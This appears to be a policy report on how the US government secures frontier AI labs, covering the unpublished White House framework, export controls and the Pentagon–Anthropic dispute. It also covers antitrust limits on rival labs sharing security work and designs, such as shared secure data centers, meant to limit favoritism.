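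OpenAI and Anthropic also probably did not ask for it. Both had spent the summer warning about powerful open-weight models, and the framework expressly avoids restricting such models after release. Nvidia had more reason to welcome that, given its commercial stake in open models. Its staff took part in the August 4 meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. These contacts are no stronger evidence of capture, because what they discussed isn't public. Officials may also change the rule. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

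Other reported terms burden the leading labs, so if these labs captured the framework, they did not get everything they might have wanted. They would hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which their own staff could not use it freely. A month is a long delay for labs that release models weeks apart.

Secrecy is the most plausible example of a shift away from the public interest. It keeps outsiders from checking how officials treat each company, and it gives the invited firms an advantage in planning. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about the process. Investors comparing labs would also know that only the invited ones could tell whether their next models were likely to face a month's delay.

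The available evidence does not show that the labs caused a harmful term in the framework. The White House chose to keep the framework private, and none of the reporting describes a lab asking it to. Proving that the labs caused such a term would require the draft from before the July edits, the edits themselves and some record of what officials had planned to do. Protect Democracy's suit is unlikely to produce these even if it succeeds, because the group asked for the final text, the names of participating or potential companies, and the legal authority. Those records could help show who benefits from the framework, but not why officials wrote it that way. The senators' questions about industry influence address that more directly.

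The public evidence shows that large labs acted and suggests that secrecy made the policy worse for the public, but it doesn't connect the two. Although capture remains unproven, it could happen under the framework without anyone noticing, which is a good reason to publish more of the framework.

### How much has to stay secret

Defenders can reasonably reply that the government can't fully explain a program to stop foreign spies without informing those spies. The argument is strong for the classified benchmark and for details of a lab's defenses, which would help an intruder plan around those defenses. The government may also know about an attack only because it has a source inside a foreign intelligence service, and it could lose that source by explaining why it protected one lab and not another.

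The security argument for secrecy is weak for the application procedure, general eligibility conditions and definitions of basic terms. China would gain very little from learning how a start-up can ask for a review. According to Axios' sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk, so publishing it might mostly reveal how much officials have left to their own judgment.

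Whether to disclose recipients' names is a harder question. Foreign intelligence services already know about OpenAI and Google, so hiding those names protects nobody. But if the NSA announced that it had started guarding a company of 30 people, foreign spies would learn that the company had something worth stealing. A program could therefore have a good reason to hide the names of its smallest recipients, but almost no reason to hide those of its largest, which critics of favoritism most want to see.

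Critics who agree on little else object to the framework's secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an unpublished framework violates the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Aya Ibrahim, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, objects that the public can't judge the quality of the government's benchmarks or see which companies are shaping the framework. Cato and Thierer worry mainly about the government's power over business, while Ibrahim is more concerned that companies have power over the government, and neither side can find out which worry is better founded while the framework is secret.

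### Export controls and release limits in June 2026

The administration imposed export controls on a leading lab's models before it finished the framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's filing. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. The government had never used its export-control powers for a comparable purpose. Access to Mythos 5 was restored first for a group of "trusted partners," still unnamed, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

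The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. Without issuing a public order, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI did so from June 26 until it released the model on July 9. Those limits lasted 13 days, compared with 18 days of controls on Anthropic. More importantly, Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, while OpenAI delayed a launch.

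This could be political favor, since Anthropic was already in a public fight with the Pentagon and OpenAI was not. The explanation could also be innocent: officials may have learned of a danger only after Anthropic's models were on sale, and then acted earlier with OpenAI's. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what standard officials applied to each model. Five Democratic senators asked for the standards in August, along with the legal basis for the controls, the agencies responsible and the recourse available to companies. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes the standards as opaque and the government's responses as haphazard.

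The government also influenced which customers got access to the labs' models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a program giving selected organizations early access to their cybersecurity models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July both companies needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

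Labs that cooperate with the White House may be doing so more to protect themselves than to win favors. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that sources at leading labs gave avoiding "more draconian steps" as one reason for cooperating. In August, a source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This is a poor basis for a security program because a lab trying to stay in favor might accept a bad requirement without complaint, or avoid reporting a breach that would embarrass the officials protecting it.

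### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

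Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. In a March statement, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) also expressed concern about "apparent retaliation" against private partners that wanted adequate safeguards.

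The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in the dispute. A military customer can choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and commanders have good reason not to want a contractor deciding which operations a system will support. If the government had only ended the contract, it would have acted as any unhappy buyer might. The supply chain label went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

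The case suggests that one sign of political favor is a change in security support without a change in the threat. Chinese spies had as much reason to steal Anthropic's weights after the dispute as before. If the government had been guarding those weights and had stopped, it would have made the country less safe in order to punish a company. Likewise, an agency that sent OpenAI a red team because of the company's Pentagon contract would have to explain how the contract made OpenAI's models more attractive to thieves.

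The waivers that NSPM-11 allows for sharing threat intelligence would help a company in Anthropic's position, but officials can refuse them, so protection could still depend on politics.

### Close ties between labs and the security agencies

Start-up investors have been warning about an alliance between the government and a few big labs since before the current administration. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, said in a December 2024 podcast interview that Biden administration officials had advised against funding AI start-ups. He said they expected two or three large companies to work closely with the government, which would control them and protect them from competition. This is the outcome that critics of selective security support fear, but the account is one participant's memory of private meetings, and his firm profits when start-ups succeed.

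What happened to Anthropic in 2026 does not fit well with the accusation by David Sacks, another investor, that the company seeks regulatory capture. If Anthropic had real control over the government, it would have prevented the order to drop its products, the export controls, or both.

A lab could still capture part of the government despite this history, which defenders of security support can use to argue that the labs are too weak to capture anyone. The government is made up of many agencies, and the labs compete with one another. Anthropic could have influence at the NSA and enemies at the Pentagon, and OpenAI could benefit from Anthropic's troubles without having caused them. A company that has seen officials shut down a rival's products in 90 minutes also has more reason to seek influence, because having none is now riskier.

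Public ownership of some data centers and models, as Sitaraman and Pascal propose, would make officials less dependent on the labs. Public engineers who had secured their own cluster could tell officials what a security upgrade really costs, so officials would rely less on the labs for such information. But public ownership would not reduce political favoritism and could make it worse, because the officials in charge would have their own model to promote and would decide how much access rivals get to secure facilities.

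Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has used regulatory power to set companies against one another for favorable treatment. Security support would give any administration more to offer or withdraw. A lab that trained its models in a government-owned SL5 data center could lose its computing power along with its guards, and one that relied on cleared staff could lose them if the government stopped renewing clearances. In the June episode, Anthropic kept its weights, chips and engineers while it worked to get its models back on the market. A lab that had moved everything into a federal building would have had much less bargaining power.

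## Antitrust law and joint security work among rivals

Antitrust law usually won't help a developer that the government leaves out of a security program, because a government's decision to fund some firms is generally not an antitrust violation. But the firms that get support still compete with one another, and an agreement among them about threats, standards or release dates can break the law.

### Government choices and company agreements

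American antitrust statutes apply to "persons", a term that doesn't include the federal government. In *USPS v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition, and the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service. If the NSA sends red teams to two labs and refuses a third, the third lab can't sue the agency under those laws. It would have to rely on constitutional law or, in Europe and Britain, on subsidy law.

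Asking the government for favors is also lawful. In the *Noerr* case (1961), railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the Supreme Court held that lobbying doesn't violate antitrust law even when its purpose is to harm a rival. Antitrust law is therefore a poor defense against regulatory capture. The leading labs could lobby for an eligibility rule that excluded every entrant, and the entrants would probably have no antitrust remedy.

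This protection doesn't extend to deals that firms make among themselves. If the government pays for security at three labs and they agree to add the same 5% "security fee" to their prices, that is price-fixing, even if the agency that paid them knew. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended their plan to prop up gasoline prices by arguing that federal officials had encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval could not replace an exemption from Congress.

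The same rule applies to NSPM-11, the June memorandum on security partnerships, and to the industry accord that the White House unveiled in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Each company can make promises to the government without agreeing on anything with the others, but a side deal about how slowly to keep those promises would be an agreement among them.

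### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a model doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether the agreement did harm or had a good purpose. Price-fixing is the standard example. Agreements among rivals to divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se too, as are some group agreements to boycott a competitor.

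Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or keeping better products off the market.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

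Safety is hard to use as a defense under this rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by members by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Labs could still argue that working together on security gives customers a safer product. But they would struggle to defend an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition makes them careless, even though that is one of the main arguments for government support.

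If labs' joint security work violates antitrust law, private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. For example, if an unlawful joint delay deprived 10 million subscribers of improvements worth $5 a month for three months, their losses would be $150 million, and the labs could owe $450 million.

### Four things that recipients might do together

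Sharing data about attackers carries the least antitrust risk of anything recipients might do together. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that exchanges of information between rivals are not always harmful and can make markets work better. Rivals can't learn a lab's prices from an intruder's network address. The danger is that labs may also share business information. If Lab A warns Lab B about a suspicious reseller that bought $2 million of access at a 40% discount, the reseller's name may help Lab B detect theft, but the discount mainly helps Lab B set its own prices.

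A common security standard is usually lawful if the process for writing it is fair. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how incumbents can abuse that process. Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. When a private fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code, they packed the meeting with new members recruited solely to vote against it. The Supreme Court held that the *Noerr* protection for lobbying didn't cover this. Labs could similarly face antitrust liability if they packed a private standards body to require a type of building that only they owned, but urging the NSA to adopt the same requirement would probably count as lobbying.

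The legal risk grows when a standard controls access to something that rivals need. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused to approve a manufacturer's gas heater, and gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for unapproved heaters. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue without proving harm to the wider market. The AI equivalent would be an agreement among cloud companies and leading labs to deny chips to any developer without their security certificate.

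The legality of excluding a rival from a secure data center depends on who makes the decision and how much the rival needs the space. If officials alone choose the users of a government-owned facility, there is no agreement among competitors. If the labs run the facility and vote to keep a rival out, Section 1 applies. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a case about a purchasing cooperative that expelled a member, reserves per se treatment mostly for groups with market power or exclusive access to something essential to competition.

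An entrant could probably meet that test if the country had only one SL5 data center and the law required every frontier model to be in one. It would have a much weaker case if it could sell its models without SL5. The labs could also defend excluding it by showing that the data center was full or that the entrant's staff had failed background checks.

Agreements to limit releases carry the most antitrust risk. Suppose three labs discover the same flaw in their safeguards and agree to wait two weeks while their engineers build a shared fix. A court might treat the delay as a small part of a useful project and apply the rule of reason. But if the labs agree only that none of them will release a more capable model until spring, the delay is the whole agreement, which limits output and could be illegal per se.

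### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

The leading labs already have a body for working together on safety, the Frontier Model Forum. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who helped develop a proposed antitrust exemption, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, nor are any start-ups or smaller companies.

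The forum isn't unlawful just because its members are large. A start-up suing it would have to show that the members had agreed to keep it out, and probably also that it couldn't compete without the forum's information. The second point would be hard to prove today, because warnings about suspicious accounts are useful but a developer can build and sell a model without them. It would be easier to prove if membership became a condition for getting security support or buying chips. Three of the six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent hardware to other labs.

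Rivals might need to cooperate to detect distillation. An attacker could open 30 accounts at each of three labs and keep each account's traffic low enough to look normal. Each lab would see 30 unremarkable customers, but if the labs compared payment details and network addresses, they might discover that one attacker controlled all 90 accounts. CNAS has suggested that American companies share this kind of data, along with patterns of behavior and coded versions of prompts that can be matched without revealing the text.

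Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made its members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. He also testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

Meserole is in a good position to know what the members discuss, but he also runs an organization whose members would benefit from an exemption. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and a lab that doesn't want to help a rival can cite legal risk as the reason. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar point when endorsing the proposed exemption, arguing that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

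Acting jointly on shared data is riskier than sharing it. If three labs agreed to ban every account on a common list, a customer listed by mistake would lose all three suppliers at once. That customer could be an American entrant that the labs suspected of training a rival model on their outputs. The labs could reduce both the legal risk and the harm to entrants by sharing the evidence and letting each lab decide for itself whom to ban.

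Government guidance could make some agreements between labs unnecessary. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have NIST develop such guidance and bring the industry together on cyber defense. Labs that all followed the same published advice could end up with similar defenses without agreeing on them. Entrants could use the advice too, although attackers could also read it.

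### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected companies early access to its Mythos Preview model, raises a different problem. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, but let more than 40 companies use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The companies included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike.

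Madhavi Singh argues in *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that the project could violate Section 1. The partners share technical data and best practices, which could lead them to act alike at the expense of firms outside the group. They also get access to Mythos that their competitors can't have. Google can use it to secure its browser while competing browser makers wait, and CrowdStrike has an advantage over smaller security firms. Singh believes courts could treat this as a "concerted refusal to deal", a joint decision not to do business with someone, which can be illegal per se.

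The strength of an excluded firm's antitrust claim depends heavily on who chose the partners. A single company is generally free to choose its customers. If Anthropic alone decided to supply CrowdStrike and not a smaller security firm, the agreement would be between a supplier and a customer. *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) limits the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors, so the smaller firm would have to win under the rule of reason. It would have a much stronger case if it found an email in which CrowdStrike and another partner asked Anthropic to exclude it.

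Anthropic would also have a good answer under the rule of reason, because each extra customer is another chance for the model to leak or be misused, and the partners maintain software that many other people rely on. Singh is skeptical of such claims and recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, although the large-scale harms it warned of never came. But the danger is hard to dismiss as marketing after the government tests in July, when the best closed models fully exploited about half of a set of browser flaws.

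Even if the danger justified a short list of partners, it might not justify this one. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not on it, and Singh could not tell how Anthropic had decided which companies operated critical infrastructure. A restriction reasonable for two months could also become unreasonable after a year, once the partners had fixed their worst flaws. The government's later role in approving partners makes a private conspiracy less likely, but it would not excuse one.

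Singh suggests asking the Justice Department to review the project rather than ending it. The department could examine how long access would stay exclusive and whether partners were using the model to improve their products as well as to fix flaws. It could also check that the partners' best practices didn't become an industry standard that excluded others. These would also be sensible limits for a security program that serves only a few labs.

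### Legal routes that already exist

Companies that want to cooperate on security already have at least four ways to reduce their antitrust risk.

| Route | What companies get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a plan | Often takes months and doesn't prevent private lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and no triple damages if they notify the government | Needs a written agreement and doesn't protect limits on sales or releases |
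| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threat data and helping one another respond | Temporary, and may not cover distillation or dangerous models |
| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | A defense against antitrust suits for actions that follow the agreement | The government has to sponsor and supervise it |

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that frontier labs have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing options that differ in how much protection and government oversight they involve.

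Just Security considers the existing routes too slow or too narrow. It argues that a researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw should be able to call a counterpart at another lab that day, without waiting months for a letter. This is a good objection for emergencies, but many parts of a security program take years. Labs that wanted to develop tamper-resistant chips together could easily sign an agreement, notify the government under the cooperative research act and wait for a letter. Speed also depends partly on the government's willingness to act quickly. Singh notes that the Justice Department issued several letters on an expedited timeline during the COVID-19 pandemic so companies could work together on protective equipment and medicine.

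Government guidance has recently become less helpful. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. Even good guidance would have limited effect, because it reflects only what federal agencies plan to do and doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber threat data, but Congress still thought it necessary to pass the 2015 act.

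The 2015 act probably covers a warning that hackers are trying to copy a lab's weights, because that is an ordinary attack on a computer system. Coverage of warnings about distillation is less certain, because the act doesn't apply to conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, and some distillers are paying customers who break the usage rules. The case for coverage would be stronger if distillers used fake identities or stolen accounts. The act doesn't clearly cover a warning that a model could help design a virus.

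The act is also due to expire in December 2026, when a temporary extension ends, and 35 industry groups want Congress to renew it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal has stalled partly because some politicians object to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A broader AI bill from Representative Lori Trahan would extend the act through fiscal 2035. If the act lapsed, labs would lose their clearest protection for sharing threat data.

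Of the four, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could probably protect the widest range of joint work. The government invites companies to develop a plan that serves national defense, and the attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive plan wouldn't achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Government supervision makes it harder for the companies to turn the plan into a cartel. But the government also decides whether to have an agreement and which companies to invite, so this route could have the same favoritism problem as security support.

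### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a new exemption on July 23, 2026, with a House version from Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would cover joint work on six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security
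- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weak protection against unauthorized access, if it creates a substantial risk of any of these or benefits one of the four countries.

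Any two organizations outside the federal government could exchange information about these risks or "assistance" with them. Assistance includes software, hardware, data, staff and other resources, so the exemption would allow much more than warnings. For example, Lab A could lend Lab B ten security engineers and a rack of tamper-resistant servers. The organizations would have to act in good faith, and all but an insubstantial part of their joint work would have to address these risks. Anyone who received help would also need reasonable controls on its use, so Lab B could not let the borrowed engineers work on its next product.

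A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and the notices would be secret.

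To use the exemption, a company that was sued would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. The bill borrows a definition of antitrust law that includes state laws consistent with the federal ones, so the exemption would also apply to those state laws. Agency guidance cannot exempt companies from state law.

The bill's exclusions are narrower than its supporters suggest. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolization and boycotts. In the text, however, that list covers only exchanges of information and assistance, not joint delays. A price-fixing deal disguised as a delay would still not be protected, because its purpose would not be to reduce a security risk. A sincere agreement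 that happened to shut out a competitor is harder to classify. The clause allows companies to limit "training" without specifying that it must be their own, so cloud companies could argue that they may deny chips to a lab they consider insecure. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could easily rule it out in the text.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop joint work that violated antitrust law. But if the companies had proved that they acted in good faith and solely for security, the attorney general would have to show that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall, and harm to competition would not be enough. A joint delay that made AI somewhat safer could therefore continue even if it drove two entrants out of business.

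Ten days before, the same senators submitted an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment was narrower in that it protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the July 23 bill protects the agreement to delay itself. But the newer bill is tighter in another way, because it drops "national economic security" from the kinds of harm to infrastructure that could justify joint action. Companies might have used that phrase to defend their own profits.

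### What the exemption would do for small developers

Just Security argues that the exemption would also help smaller developers, which have less money for legal advice and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Two 30-person start-ups could jointly hire a security engineer, or warn each other about a fake job applicant, with less fear of a lawsuit. The exemption has no size or revenue test, so in this respect it is more open than most of the eligibility rules for security support.

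The bill would allow labs to cooperate, but it wouldn't require the large ones to admit a start-up to their meetings, sell it their tools or send it their warnings. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could share much more with each other without opening it to others, and might then improve their security faster than outsiders could. The ban on boycotts in the information-sharing clause might help a start-up that the members had agreed to shut out, but not one they had never invited.

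An exempt delay could help an entrant that stayed out of it. If the leaders all held their next models for three months, an entrant six months behind could close half the gap in released models. It would gain less if the leaders kept training in private during the delay. If the leaders persuaded cloud companies to enforce the delay on everyone, the entrant would lose its chance to catch up. Because the notices would be secret, it might not know why it could no longer rent chips.

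The burden of proof also matters more to a small company. A large lab can pay lawyers for three years to prove that its purpose was security, but a start-up might settle in the first month. An exemption that protected only the exchange of simple data, such as network addresses and stolen account details, could reasonably put the burden on the plaintiff.

The bill's published endorsements come mostly from policy groups and trade associations. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers, and they include no start-up building frontier models. But some supporters are not close to the large labs, including the Association for Competitive Technology and Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass. Slater acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was written well enough to minimize the danger.

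### The dispute over a joint slowdown

AI companies later wanted more than this bill. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implied that the leading labs wanted to protect their position from competitors. In their October essay *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed other rules for safety talks between the companies.

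Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders slow down, entrants get time to catch up. If everyone has to stop at today's level, the leaders keep their customers and save the billions of dollars they would have spent trying to beat one another, so a slowdown can appeal even to a company that doesn't care about safety.

If model developers compete as fiercely as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson believes, a joint slowdown would also suppress a lot of useful competition. Ferguson will now have more influence over the labs. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on October 4 that Ferguson and the director of national intelligence would lead the White House's "Super Intelligence Force".

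Customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement beyond the labs' similar behavior, since each lab might have slowed down for its own reasons. The suit also shows why labs might not feel safe relying on Justice Department guidance. The department could promise not to sue, but it could not stop subscribers from suing. The Schiff–Banks bill probably wouldn't help the defendants either, because it requires notice before a delay starts.

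The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports how antitrust experts who took part in a November forum think the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed an exemption from Congress, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be useful instead. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the *Professional Engineers* decision allows agencies to excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, and feared that if they could, they would soon excuse it for other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption.

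The forum's arguments are useful, but the Chamber chose the participants and did not report how many held each view. The forum's question was also about slowdowns, where the antitrust danger is greatest. An expert who opposed an exemption for slowdowns could still support one for sharing distillers' network addresses.

Government rules could make some of these agreements unnecessary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If every lab pauses to meet the same official deadline, none of them needs a deal with a rival. Schiff has also introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A regulator could then delay a dangerous release, and the public could hold it accountable, unlike a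 private group of labs. But officials would also gain another power that they could use to favor one company over another.

The narrower exemption has not made clear progress since the summer. The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that the senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one point in the year, but it is unclear whether the final version will include one. Congress could still pass the information-sharing clause without the clause on joint delays. That would let labs act together against distillation while keeping joint delays, the most serious threat to competition, under ordinary antitrust law.

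## Program designs that could limit favoritism

Antitrust law leaves the government free to choose which labs it protects, so limits on favoritism have to come from the design of the support program. Some designs remove the need for the government to choose recipients, while others make its choice easier to check or reverse. Most of these designs provide somewhat less security.

### Security technology open to all

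A government can avoid favoring any lab by paying for security research and publishing the results. Officials still choose who does the research, but any developer can use it. This largely resolves the fairness objection, and leading labs would have little to steer in their own favor except the research agenda.

Part of the groundwork is already public in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for a nonprofit task force. The draft builds on security controls that NIST had already published, so an entrant can compare its plans with a familiar checklist. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the draft, which could bias it toward the way large labs work. But entrants can at least see the requirements they object to, whereas the White House's framework is unpublished.

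*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of improving AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. An open collection of trusted tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, though it wasn't among the ten most important priorities. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to labs, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The open collection isn't one of their examples, which is a reason to trust its ranking a little more.

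Publishing a tool does not ensure that anyone installs it, however. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost and lack of organizational capacity can delay adoption even when a fix exists. A 30-person start-up may have no one available to set up even free software, so open research probably needs to come with some hands-on help.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models in return for shared rights to the results and early access to them. Small developers have less to contribute, so this design could repeat a problem with SEMATECH, whose members got new equipment before everyone else.

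Two of Kraprayoon's other suggestions would be more open. In a patent pool, a company gets access to all the patented technology in the pool through one agreement. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that meets a stated specification, such as a secure environment for large training clusters. Any supplier can try to meet the specification, so officials don't have to pick a winner in advance.

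Attackers can read published research too, which matters more for physical protection than for software. Someone who knows where a tamper sensor is can try to drill around it, while software engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defense works and try to make it hold anyway. The government could license its most sensitive anti-tamper methods to chip makers instead of labs. Any developer could then buy a protected chip without learning how the protection worked.

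### A shared facility on equal terms

A secure data center has limited space, so publishing its blueprints doesn't determine who gets to use it. If the government owns the site, as the Institute for Progress proposes, it can set the terms of access.

Sitaraman and Pascal describe two rules from railroad and utility regulation that would help limit favoritism. A nondiscrimination rule requires the operator to serve all customers without favoritism or price discrimination. Structural separation keeps the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that use it. Railroads, for example, were banned from owning coal companies, because a railroad that owned one would have had a reason to overcharge other coal companies or refuse their freight. Sitaraman and Pascal want both rules to apply to chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. Applied to a secure data center,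 structural separation would rule out Google or Microsoft as the operator, since both develop models.

Equal prices don't guarantee equal access when a shared secure site is full. An auction would favor the richest labs, and a waiting list would favor the labs that heard about the site first. A better rule might reserve 70% of the space for the models that a hostile state would gain most from stealing, and 30% for developers with no secure site of their own. The minimum rental would also have to be small enough for an entrant to afford.

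The draft SL5 standard lets researchers work from remote offices, but each office has to meet the same requirements as the data center, including controlled entrances and, where it applies, shielding. A start-up that rents chips at a fair price could still be unable to afford a compliant office. Shared secure offices in a few cities would help with this expense.

The main security drawback of a shared site is that it puts several labs' models in one place. Suppose five labs each keep one model at a separate site with a 4% yearly chance of theft, and a shared site would cut that chance to 2%. If one break-in at the shared site exposed all five models, the expected number of stolen models would fall from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But the chance of losing all five in the same year would rise from about one in 10 million to one in 50, assuming that thefts from the separate sites were independent.

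Separating the tenants from one another would reduce this danger. The draft standard keeps weights in isolated "enclaves", each within a single building, and limits how fast data can leave them. A shared site could give each developer its own enclave, but the tenants might still depend on the same guards, power supply and chip vendor.

The draft also allows large transfers on encrypted physical media, such as locked drives under escort. An open-weight developer could use these transfers to move its weights out for release, and a tenant could use them to leave after a dispute with the government. A right to leave with its weights would better protect the tenant from political pressure, though the tenant would still need somewhere else to go.

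A government could test these rules in a pilot before committing tens of billions of dollars. In their 2026 memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommend a small pilot for running trained models securely, to test feasibility and cost. A pilot could also show whether a small developer can use the site in practice.

### Help that begins before the frontier

A tiered program gives some help to many developers and reserves the scarcest help for a few. It is mainly an answer to the problem of protection that arrives too late. One version might look like this:

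| Tier | Who qualifies | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any domestic developer that trains models | Threat warnings, free software, advice |
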